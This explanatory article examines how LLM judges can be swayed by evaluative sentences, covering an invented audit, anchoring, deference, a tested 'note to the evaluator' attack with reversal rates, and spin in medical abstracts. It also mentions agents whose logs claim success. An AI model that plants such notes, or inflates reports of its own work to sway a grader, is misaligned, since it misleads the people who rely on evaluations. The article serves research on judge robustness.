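# How a summary sentence can override the facts in an LLM's judgment of a document

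## LLM judges and sentences that state a verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, classifies or compares material in place of a human evaluator. Developers adopted LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Comparing two versions of a chatbot on five thousand questions, for example, requires reading ten thousand answers, which a model can do overnight. LLM judges now also mark exam solutions, check whether software agents did what their users asked, and sort documents by whether they meet some standard.

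The material an LLM judge reads often contains opinion as well as fact. For example, a research paper ends with a conclusion, an audit report with an overall assessment, and an agent's log with a statement that the task is complete. An evaluative sentence states a verdict on the material, such as "good", "failed" or "safe", rather than a fact from it. If it is also presented as a summary of the document it appears in or beside, it is a summary sentence. Usually the sentence and the facts agree, so it matters little which the judge relies on. When they disagree, the judge can follow either the facts, as its user presumably wanted, or the sentence.

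### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest LLM judge is a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example. It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the score. The question and the response come after these instructions.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes judging as a function from an input (p, q, R) to an output (c, j). The input consists of the protocol p, which gives the kind of judgment wanted and the rubric (the list of criteria); the original question q; and the set R of responses to be judged. The output consists of an optional written critique c and the judgment j.

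*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser scheme that suits documents better. It separates the content to be judged from the instruction, which holds the task, the form of judgment and an open-ended set of extra fields, such as rubrics, criteria weights, reference materials, formatting requirements and other metadata. Because the set is open-ended, an earlier score or a colleague's comment can be included alongside the rubric. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Headings and tags may separate the evidence from someone's opinion of it, but only if whoever built the prompt added them.

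In pointwise judging, an LLM judge sees one item and returns a score or a label. In pairwise judging it sees two and returns a preference, and in listwise judging it sees several and returns a ranking. Some newer systems, called "decision models", write no critique or any other text. They answer a yes/no, multiple-choice or graded-scale question with a probability, in a single pass. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tests fourteen of them. A probability or a score can reveal a small shift in the judge's assessment that a pass/fail label would hide.

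Ordinary uses of LLM judges differ in how much information the judge is given. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge marks a student's mathematical solution against a rubric and a reference answer, and has to identify missing steps and give partial credit. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 workflows in which an agent calls software tools and a judge checks the calls. On hard queries without a known right answer, all the judges were between 77% and 82% accurate, regardless of size. *FrontierFinance* (2026) has a judge grade financial models built by AI agents. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still scored the agents' work higher than the experts did. In document screening, a judge reads audit reports, grant applications or paper abstracts and returns a verdict such as "accept" or "reject", and often nobody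 checks the individual verdicts.

### An invented supplier audit

The following example is invented. A company that buys metal parts asks an LLM judge whether a supplier meets its purchasing standard, and the standard requires a supplier to pass at least six of eight checks. The judge receives the standard and the audit report, whose results are these:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| On-time delivery | Failed |
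| Defect rate | Failed |
| Calibration of instruments | Failed |
| Batch traceability | Failed |
| Staff training records | Passed |
| Follow-up of complaints | Failed |
| Fire safety | Passed |
| Storage of materials | Failed |

The report ends: "Overall, the supplier performed well."

The supplier passed two checks and needed six, so it does not meet the standard. The factual content (the statements, data or records from which one can work out the right verdict) settles the matter by a count, with no need to weigh one check against another. The closing sentence does not change the number of passes or the threshold. It may be true in some sense. The auditor may have been pleased with the progress if the supplier failed all eight checks last year, or may have been polite, but the supplier is not compliant in either case.

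In an override, the judge would answer "meets the standard" when it reads the full report and "does not meet the standard" when it reads the same report without the last sentence. A judge that answers "meets the standard" both times has miscounted or misread the rule, so the sentence did not cause the error. Designing such comparisons properly takes more care than deleting a line. The judge's critique may not reveal the error. A judge could list all six failures correctly, write that the supplier performed well overall despite some shortcomings, and approve it.

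A sentence that states a verdict can also shift the judge's score without overriding the facts. Suppose the judge scores compliance from 1 to 10 and the company accepts suppliers that score 7 or higher. If the sentence raises a supplier's score from 2 to 4, the company still rejects that supplier. The same increase could change the decision for a supplier that would otherwise score just below 7.

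### Where the sentence comes from

In the audit, the document's author wrote the sentence that states the verdict. An auditor who visited the site may well know things that the eight rows leave out, so an overall impression is useful for a question the rows don't settle, such as whether the management is competent. But that impression has no bearing on whether two is at least six.

A document may include a verdict from an earlier reviewer, such as a colleague's note, "looked at this in March, fine to approve", or a previous LLM judge's score of 8 out of 10 in a metadata field. How much weight the verdict deserves depends largely on whether the reviewer saw evidence that the current judge lacks, and the judge often has no way to find out.

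A verdict from the work's producer is a different case because the producer has a stake in the result. For example, a supplier may assure the buyer in a cover letter that it has resolved all outstanding issues, or a coding agent may end its log by reporting success. Subramanian tested a related but extreme case by appending a "note to the evaluator" to the wrong answer in pairs from two benchmarks and counting how many correct verdicts the note reversed. The note reversed between 0.0% and 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the fourteen decision models, and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. It reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% for four larger text-writing judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 77.3% for a small one, Qwen3.5-4B.

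These rates do not carry over to a mild closing sentence, because a note addressed to the grader is closer to an attack than to a summary. In both cases, though, accuracy on clean material seems to be a poor guide to how well a model resists being swayed. On LLMBar, one of the two benchmarks, the models DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide scored 88.3% and 88.5%, but the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and nearly half of Mercury-Decide's.

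Finally, the sentence can come from the evaluation pipeline, meaning the software and prompts around the judge. A company with forty-page audit reports might have one model condense them before another judges them, and the condensed version might open with "generally strong performance". Or the person writing the prompt might ask the judge to explain why the supplier did well. Such a sentence adds no evidence to what is in the document, because it is either based on the document or has no source. But it appears next to the rubric, so the judge might reasonably treat it as part of the instructions.

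In the scheme that Chen and colleagues use, sentences from authors and producers mostly appear in the content, and sentences from reviewers and pipelines mostly appear in the instruction. Whoever runs the evaluation can leave out an earlier score or a leading question, but removing the auditor's conclusion means editing the document itself. For some purposes, such as judging whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data, the judge needs to see the conclusion in order to assess it.

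### The wheel of fortune

Psychologists have measured a similar weakness in people. In the best-known experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

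Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a value or verdict seen beforehand. A sentence can also move a judge through its wording, or because the judge takes it as the testimony of someone who knows better, but these are separate mechanisms. The result is striking because everybody in the room could see that the number came from a wheel and had nothing to do with the United Nations.

The audit differs from the wheel experiment in two ways. The auditor's sentence is at least about the supplier, so there is more reason to heed it than a random number. But the judge has all eight results and could count them, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants had no list of member states and were guessing. The result would have been much stranger if they had read the list, counted the countries and still moved their estimates toward the wheel's number.

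The human experiment gives a reason to suspect that a stray verdict can sway an LLM judge, but less reason to expect this when the judge can plainly see the answer. Experiments on language models are needed to test whether they behave like the human participants. If anchoring requires uncertainty, the stray verdict's effect depends a good deal on how reliably judges can work out the right verdict from a document when no misleading sentence is present.

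### How well judges read a supplied document

The first benchmark devoted to this question gave a discouraging answer. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses. Each pair comes with a request and a context, which is either a set of passages that a search system retrieved or a text to summarise. The contexts average about 1,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read text) and the longest run to nearly 10,000. The judge has to pick the better response by a fixed order of criteria:

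1. If the context contains the answer, answering beats refusing. If it does not, refusing beats making something up.
2. Between two real answers, the one that the context supports wins.
3. If the context supports both, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and earned credit only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure, called consistent accuracy. The best of twenty models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

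That average combines very different results. When the context contained the answer, o1 correctly preferred the answer to the refusal in 96.0% of pairs. On question answering, it picked the response that was faithful to the context in 84.4% of pairs. Its worst scores were for conciseness (15.3% and 27.0%), where judges' known preference for longer answers probably worked against it. Without the two conciseness splits, it averages about 67%. When the context did not contain the answer, o1 preferred the honest refusal to the invented answer in both orders only 48.4% of the time. This result bears most on misleading sentences, because the invented answer was a fluent claim that the document did not support.

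Xu and colleagues also checked whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reason. They had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and discard correct verdicts based on the wrong criterion, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4o itself scored only 45.8% on the benchmark, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate, but its direction is believable. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge used the relevant part of the text. Accuracy also fell as contexts and responses got longer, and response length had the larger effect.

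Later work on the same benchmark has scored higher than 55%, mostly by training small models for the task. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained a model with 24 billion parameters on 4,000 suitable pairs and reached 75.2%. The gain over o1 is smaller than it looks, because their model scores each response separately, so the order cannot matter and random choice earns 50%. Models they trained on the same kind of pairs without the documents reached at most 56.9%. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used 373 pairs from the benchmark, again with chance at 50%. General open-weight models scored between 54.3% and 62.0% before special training, and the best model after training scored 72.7%. Neither group tested a 2026 frontier model, so it is unknown how today's strongest judges would do under the original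 rules.

They would surely beat o1 on short, self-contained material. JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, with no document to consult. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with the benchmark's reference labels 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, excluding ties. Subramanian finds 94.7% for Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning.

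Long documents look harder to judge. LongJudgeBench, built by Chen and colleagues, compares judges with human experts on research reports, surveys, stories and reviews that average more than 9,000 tokens. With a plain prompt, average agreement was 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.46 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for GLM-5.1. Some of the disagreement is surely about taste, since one of the tasks is to choose the better piece of creative writing. Rubrics did not reliably help. One raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 0.47 to 0.71 on a set of research reports, and another lowered it from 0.33 to 0.20 when the model ranked scientific surveys by content. The strongest decision models match GPT-5.6 without reasoning on short pairs, but Subramanian finds them 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6 on long inputs.

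A current frontier model can probably count two passes in a table of eight results. It is much more likely to lose count if the same results are scattered over forty pages, with some in footnotes and one in an appendix. A judge that has lost count can still rely on the auditor's last sentence.

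## Anchoring, framing, deference and testimony

Suppose the judge in the supplier audit reads "Overall, the supplier performed well" and approves a supplier that failed six of eight checks. Anchoring, framing and deference are three possible explanations. People often use these terms loosely, but each explanation predicts different behavior from the judge.

Anchoring pulls a score toward the anchor, and the strength of the pull varies. In a simple model, the final score is s + w(a − s), where s is the score the judge would give without the anchor, a is the anchor, and w is the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. With s = 2 and w = 0.25, an earlier score of 10 raises the judge's score to 4, and an earlier score of 6 raises it to 3. The judge does not have to trust the anchor's source, and even a number from a wheel of fortune can have this effect.

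A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording when the facts stay the same. "The supplier passed two of eight checks" and "the supplier failed six of eight checks" report the same result. If the judge gives a higher score after reading the first sentence than after reading the second, the wording caused the difference. Neither sentence states a verdict, so the judge can't be anchoring on a suggested score or trusting someone else's assessment.

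Deference is adopting someone else's stated verdict over one's own reading of the evidence. A deferring judge adopts the whole verdict rather than moving partway toward it, and does so more often when the speaker has more authority. A note saying "Fine to approve" should therefore sway such a judge more often if it comes from the head of quality control than if it comes from a trainee.

The auditor's closing sentence could work in all three ways, because it contains a verdict, is warmly worded and comes from an auditor. Pass/fail labels make the three effects harder to separate. If the company accepts scores of 7 and above, a model that moves its score from 6 to 7 produces the same label as one that simply adopts the auditor's verdict. To tell the effects apart, an experimenter has to vary the value, the wording and the speaker one at a time.

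Deference is also often sensible. People constantly rely on testimony, meaning statements that someone in a position to know offers as evidence, and a judge that ignored all testimony would discard information. So the claim that the judge was wrong to follow the auditor needs an argument.

### The argument that the sentence should not matter

The argument is short:

1. The facts shown to the judge fix the right verdict.
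2. The sentence adds no information beyond those facts.
3. Therefore the verdict should not depend on the sentence.

It works for the audit, where the standard requires six passes and the table contains two. If the facts make the verdict certain, the premise about the sentence is redundant. That premise matters in the more common case where the facts only make one verdict likely.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a general version in terms of probability. In its example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%. The sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that learning it is also night should not change the 90% estimate, because night affects the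 pavement only through the sprinkler.

Yudkowsky thinks that expertise works in much the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Someone who knows the argument in full therefore learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If we treat the eight results as the argument and the auditor as the expert, this is the case against following the auditor's sentence. It assumes that the judge has the whole argument and can follow it, and Yudkowsky accepts that neither is ever quite true. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and it can take decades of experience to judge whether a step is sound. One commenter on the essay adds that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

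### What the document leaves out

The commenter's point applies to many real documents. Both premises fail on a question that the eight rows don't settle, such as whether the management is competent, because the auditor may have seen things at the plant that are not in the table. "Performed well" is a poor report of what the auditor saw, since the judge cannot tell what it is based on, but it is still evidence.

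The argument can also fail when the judge misreads the document. A forty-page report may contain enough to settle the verdict, but a judge that has lost count of the failures can still get it wrong. An accurate summary adds no information to the report, but it can correct the miscount. If the summary contradicts the judge's first count, the judge should recount the failures in the report and trust the new count.

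How much the judge should listen therefore depends on where the sentence came from and how sure the judge is of its own reading.

### Weighing a reviewer against the facts

Bayes' rule determines how far testimony should move a judge. The judge multiplies the odds of a claim before hearing a statement by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

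Suppose half of all suppliers meet the standard, and the judge's reading of a messy report favours failure 4 to 1. The chance of a pass is then 20%. An independent reviewer, who is right 80% of the time about good and bad suppliers alike, says the supplier passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the odds of a pass from 1 to 4 to even, so the judge should now think a pass as likely as a failure.

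If the report is clear and the judge's reading favours failure 99 to 1, a "pass" from the same reviewer raises the odds of a pass from 1:99 to 4:99. That is about a 4% chance, so the judge should still fail the supplier. The table gives the chance of a pass for other combinations when the reviewer has said "pass".

| Judge's reading favours failure by | Reviewer right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% | 99% |
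|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 31% | 68% | 92% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |

A judge can be right to reverse its verdict on an unclear document because of one sentence from a good reviewer. If the document is clear, even a reviewer who errs only once in a hundred cases should move the judge no further than even odds.

These figures assume that the reviewer is as reliable about bad suppliers as about good ones, but many reviewers are lenient. If a reviewer passes 95% of good suppliers and 60% of bad ones, a "pass" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and would raise the chance that the supplier is good from 20% to 28%. If an auditor ends every report with praise, that praise has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and should be ignored.

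The ratio is also 1 for a sentence that an experimenter assigns at random, since it appears as often beside bad reports as beside good ones. A sentence derived only from the facts in the report should not change the odds of a judge that has read those facts correctly, because the odds already include them and the judge would be counting them twice.

Experimenters usually present a random sentence as the opinion of a reviewer or an expert. A judge that knows the sentence is random should give it no weight, but a judge that believes the attribution may reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. To show that a model gives a sentence too much weight, it helps to tell the model how reliable the source is.

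### Advice of known accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then told it that another model, which was fictitious, had chosen one of the options and was right between 50% and 100% of the time. In some conditions they also hid Gemma's first answer from it, so that seeing it could not affect the final answer.

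An ideal observer who has confidence c in an answer, and hears an adviser of accuracy p recommend the other one, should switch only if c is below p. Gemma switched much more readily when its first answer was hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below a confidence of | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
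| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma was told in the prompt that an adviser with 50% accuracy is tossing a coin. Not every switch was due to the advice, because Gemma's answers were partly random and sometimes changed when it received no advice. But its confidence also changed too much. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far.

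Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, which fits deference. Its response to advice no more accurate than a coin toss looks more like anchoring, though it could also be deference that discounts bad sources too little. Letting Gemma see its own first answer reduced switching under opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice. These models are now old, and they were recalling latitudes from memory, whereas a judge with a table of results in front of it has a better reason to be confident.

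*BASIL* (2025) uses a similar standard to measure sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. It collects a model's initial probabilities, uses Bayes' rule to calculate what they should be after new evidence, and compares the results with the probabilities the model then gives. This can separate a reasonable update from an excessive one even when nobody knows the right answer. But it only tests consistency, so a model with absurd initial probabilities would do well if it updated them properly.

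### Changing the narrator without stating a verdict

Moral disputes are a harder case than audits because the facts of a quarrel often don't settle who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information.

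Two of the rewrites changed how the story was narrated without stating a verdict. One kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". It changed 27.3% of verdicts, for an average of 24.3% across the two. By comparison, 8.3% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again, and trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5%.

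Six other rewrites added a sentence meant to shift the blame. Some sentences stated a verdict, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", and others made a factual claim, such as that the other person had behaved this way before. Together, these six rewrites changed only 10.8% of verdicts.

If the results are taken at face value, changing the narrator changed the models' judgments more than twice as often as sentences that argued for a verdict did. This would be a framing effect, because a change of narrator gives the models no verdict to drift toward or adopt. It would also complicate testing an LLM judge by rewriting documents, since rewriting an audit report could change the judge's verdict for reasons unrelated to the report's conclusion.

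However, the instructions changed along with the stories. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered its crude labels. The prompt for the third-person versions did not name the forum and offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault", though it still used the forum's crude word when it asked about the main person. The paper says at one point that the instructions were identical, but the templates in its appendix differ. In this study, changing only the prompt also changed many verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, changed 22.5%. The new prompts and labels could therefore account for much of the point-of-view effect.

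The facts may also have changed slightly. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can change how much agency or intent a reader sees in the narrator.

The sentences that did state a verdict moved the models toward it in some cases and away from it in others. Claims that other people blamed the narrator increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The models could have been deferring to a majority, or responding reasonably to testimony from people who may know more than the post contains. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts against them rose by 1.9 points. In one post, a man worried that he had upset his girlfriend by questioning her wish for caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When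 his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Anchoring and deference both predict movement toward the stated verdict, so neither explains this result. The models seem to have treated the sentence as evidence about the man's character, as a human reader might. The edit also removed his question about whether he was wrong, which was a sign of doubt. In another post, the same kind of edit deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", an arguably relevant fact about the narrator.

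Across all the rewrites, the models changed a verdict that nobody was at fault 54.0% of the time and a verdict that blamed the other party 8.9% of the time. So they changed their verdicts most often where the facts left the most room for disagreement. Nobody knows the right verdict in these disputes, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake, and none of these changes counts as an override.

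### Nudges toward right and wrong answers

In June 2026, Kim and Flanigan published *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, a study that used questions with an answer key. They gave nine models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark of labelled scenarios about everyday morality, duty, justice and virtue. Before each question, they told the models, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one of the options. The favoured option matched the answer key in some cases but not in others.

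This makes it possible to count harmful flips, where a cue turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and helpful flips, where it does the reverse. With the most strongly worded notes, the average rates were:

| Questions | Correct without the note | Harmful flips, as a share of correct answers | Helpful flips, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

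The models followed good advice somewhat more than bad on factual questions, but followed both equally on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that, when making moral judgments, these models don't distinguish pressure toward a good answer from pressure toward a bad one.

The accuracy figures undermine that conclusion. With two options, 50.3% is about what random guessing would score. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the model cannot tell a helpful note from a misleading one, because each says that its answer is wrong. Helpful and harmful flips should then be equally common. These flips are not clearly irrational, since a judge with even odds of being right should follow any adviser it believes to be better than chance.

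Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models initially agreed, and again found no preference for good advice. But their sample sizes imply that the models' answers matched the key only about 51% of the time on those moral questions, compared with 78% on the factual ones. That is odd, given how often the models agreed with each other. A shared tendency to choose the same option letter would produce this pattern, and so would faulty labels. Either explanation seems more likely than GPT-4o being unable to tell right from wrong, and if either is correct, we can't learn much about moral judgment from the result.

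The factual half is better evidence, because the models usually knew the answer. A note that gave no reasons still reversed nearly a third of their correct answers on average. The rate was 6.4% for GPT-4o and 67.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. In the seven models whose confidence Kim and Flanigan could measure, the notes reversed 57.7% of correct factual answers held with confidence below 0.5 and 19.3% of those held with confidence above 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, less confident answers should change more often, but 19.3% is still a high rate for abandoning confident, correct answers because of an anonymous note.

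Notes that cited experts caused more harmful flips than notes that cited a majority: 32.8% versus 26.8% on factual questions, and 40.2% versus 34.3% on moral ones. Pure anchoring should produce no difference, because both kinds of note name the same option. Deference could explain the gap if the models give experts more authority than a majority, though the notes also differed in wording.

Kim and Flanigan then tried two changes to the instructions. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence reduced harmful flips on moral questions to 16.3%, but it reduced helpful flips to 17.2%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer raised both rates to about 51% and raised harmful flips on factual questions from 31.8% to 47.4%.

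To see what had gone wrong, they had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 cases in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then followed a misleading note. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the reasoning adopted the note's verdict. In 34.8% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the final answer followed the note. For example, one model wrote that turning up the volume changes a sound wave's amplitude and not its frequency, and concluded that Option B was incorrect, but still answered Option B.

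## Conclusions written into abstracts, headlines and papers

The auditor's closing sentence is part of the report, whereas the notes that Kim and Flanigan gave their models came from outside the question. Medical abstracts are the best-studied documents that include their own conclusions, because they put a trial's results within a few lines of the authors' verdict on them.

### Spin in medical abstracts

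Spin means presenting a trial's results as more favourable than the data support. In a randomized trial, investigators randomly assign patients to the new treatment or a comparator, such as an older drug. They name a primary outcome in advance, such as survival time. The trial usually counts as a success if the new treatment does better on that outcome by more than chance would easily explain, but the authors have to write an abstract either way.

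Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, divide spin into three groups:

- Misleading reporting, such as leaving out an outcome that disappointed or adding one that did not.
- A wrong conclusion drawn from correctly reported data.
- Unjustified extrapolation, such as extending the result to patients whom the trial did not study.

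The cited audits found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. The auditor's phrase "performed well" belongs to the second group, because all eight results are still in the report. An auditor who left out four of the failures would be in the first group, and the judge would lack the facts it needs.

Spin in an abstract can make doctors think a treatment is slightly more beneficial. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, took abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome and rewrote each one without the spin. They showed 150 clinicians an abstract with spin and another 150 an abstract without it, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The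 ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The clinicians also rated trials as 0.59 points less rigorous when the abstract had spin, so some of them may have noticed a problem with it.

### Twenty-two models read the same abstracts

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) gave the same kind of test to 22 language models. They ranged from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and seven had special training in biomedicine. All are now at least a generation or two old.

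The material was 30 pairs of abstracts from Boutron's team. Each pair described one trial, once with spin and once without, and the two versions differed in length by at most 25 words. Generic names such as "treatment A" replaced the names of the drugs. The models read one abstract at a time and answered the five questions that the clinicians had answered, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

1. Would the treatment benefit patients?
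2. How rigorous was the study?
3. How important was it?
4. Would you like to read the full article?
5. Would another trial of the treatment be interesting?

The prompt asked for a bare number and forbade any explanation.

On the first question, the models scored the spun version 3.38 points higher on average, nearly five times the clinicians' difference. The gap was 2.50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.13 for GPT-4o and 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, a small medical model. Even the smallest gap, 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B, was larger than the clinicians'. The models' gaps were also generally larger on the other questions.

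It is tempting to conclude that the wording alone moved the models by more than three points, but the versions in a pair also differ in the data they report. Here is what changed in the abstract of a breast cancer trial:

| | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed (primary outcome) | "as effective as" the comparator (P = .43) | "not more effective than" the comparator (P = .43) |
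| Time until treatment failed | Omitted | No significant difference (P = .69) |
| Deaths | Omitted | 35.4% vs. 33.5% |
| Patients who responded or stayed stable | 42.2% vs. 36.1% (P = .26) | Omitted |
| Conclusion | At least as effective, with results "slightly favoring" treatment A | Not more effective |

The P values measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, so none of these results is good evidence for either drug. But the spun version reports a secondary outcome that leans toward treatment A, and the neutral version replaces it with less favourable ones. In another pair, the spun version reports a gain among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the neutral version gives the result for the whole trial, which showed no significant difference. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the neutral one. A judge should give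 more favourable figures a higher score, so some of the 3.38 points must come from the choice of facts, though nobody knows how many. The difference in facts also complicates the comparison with clinicians, since a reader who paid closer attention to the numbers would show a larger gap than one who skimmed them.

The first question has no right answer either. The breast cancer trial compared its treatment with anastrozole, itself an effective drug. A treatment that does about as well may benefit patients a good deal, so the higher score could be the more accurate one. The conclusions in these abstracts go beyond the results, and the models could often detect this from the reported figures. But a gap between two scores doesn't show which is wrong, so none of these cases counts as an override.

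Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with GPT-4o writing the neutral versions. The average gap fell to 1.99 points, which they suspect is because GPT-4o removed spin less thoroughly than the human experts had.

### Noticing spin and discounting it

The models could often recognise spin when asked to look for it. Yun and colleagues gave them a short definition and asked whether each of the 60 cancer abstracts contained any. Average accuracy was 67%, against 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet Claude also rated the treatments 2.50 points higher in the spun versions, and models with accuracy above 80% were still generally more affected by spin than clinicians were.

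One explanation is that the models can detect spin but checked for it only when the prompt mentioned it. The rating prompt didn't define spin or warn about it, and it didn't let the models compare the conclusion with the results in writing before giving a number.

A model can also recognise that a text exaggerates without knowing by how much. For example, it can spot a positive conclusion after a non-significant primary outcome without working out how beneficial the treatment really is. To correct the score, it has to go back to the data and make its own estimate.

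Yun and colleagues tried three prompts that brought the two tasks together. All of them told the model to treat spun abstracts with more scepticism. The table shows how many points higher the models rated the benefit in the spun versions:

| Prompt | Average of 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Rating, with the model's own earlier answer about spin | 2.59 | 1.63 | 1.93 |
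| Rating, with the correct answer about spin | 1.94 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Looking for spin and rating in a single reply | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

When the prompt identified which abstracts contained spin, 1.94 points of the gap remained, so poor detection can't fully explain it. Some of the remaining gap may be a legitimate effect of the different data.

The gaps may have shrunk because the models took a few points off anything labeled "spin", rather than because they went back to the data. AlpaCare 7B, which initially had the largest gap, overshot under the combined prompt and rated the spun versions 1.29 points below the neutral ones. In the second set of abstracts, the models' own answers about spin didn't help (the gap was 2.00 points with them and 1.99 without), while the correct answers cut the gap to 1.05.

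Models look much better when the question has a definite answer. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether cancer trials had met their primary outcome. They used 250 published trials, of which 104 had failed. The models first saw only the conclusion of each abstract, and in later rounds they saw more, up to the title and full abstract. The reported precision and recall imply roughly these numbers of failed trials that the models took for successes:

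| Model | Conclusion only | Title and full abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 |
| o1 | 12 | 3 |

The two stronger models corrected most of their mistakes when they were given the results along with the misleading conclusion, while GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected far fewer. Koechli and colleagues examined ten trials that o1 got wrong from the conclusion alone but right from the full abstract. Six of the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, and two others described one treatment favorably without making clear that it was the comparator. Most of the conclusions therefore misled by omitting information that the rest of the abstract supplied.

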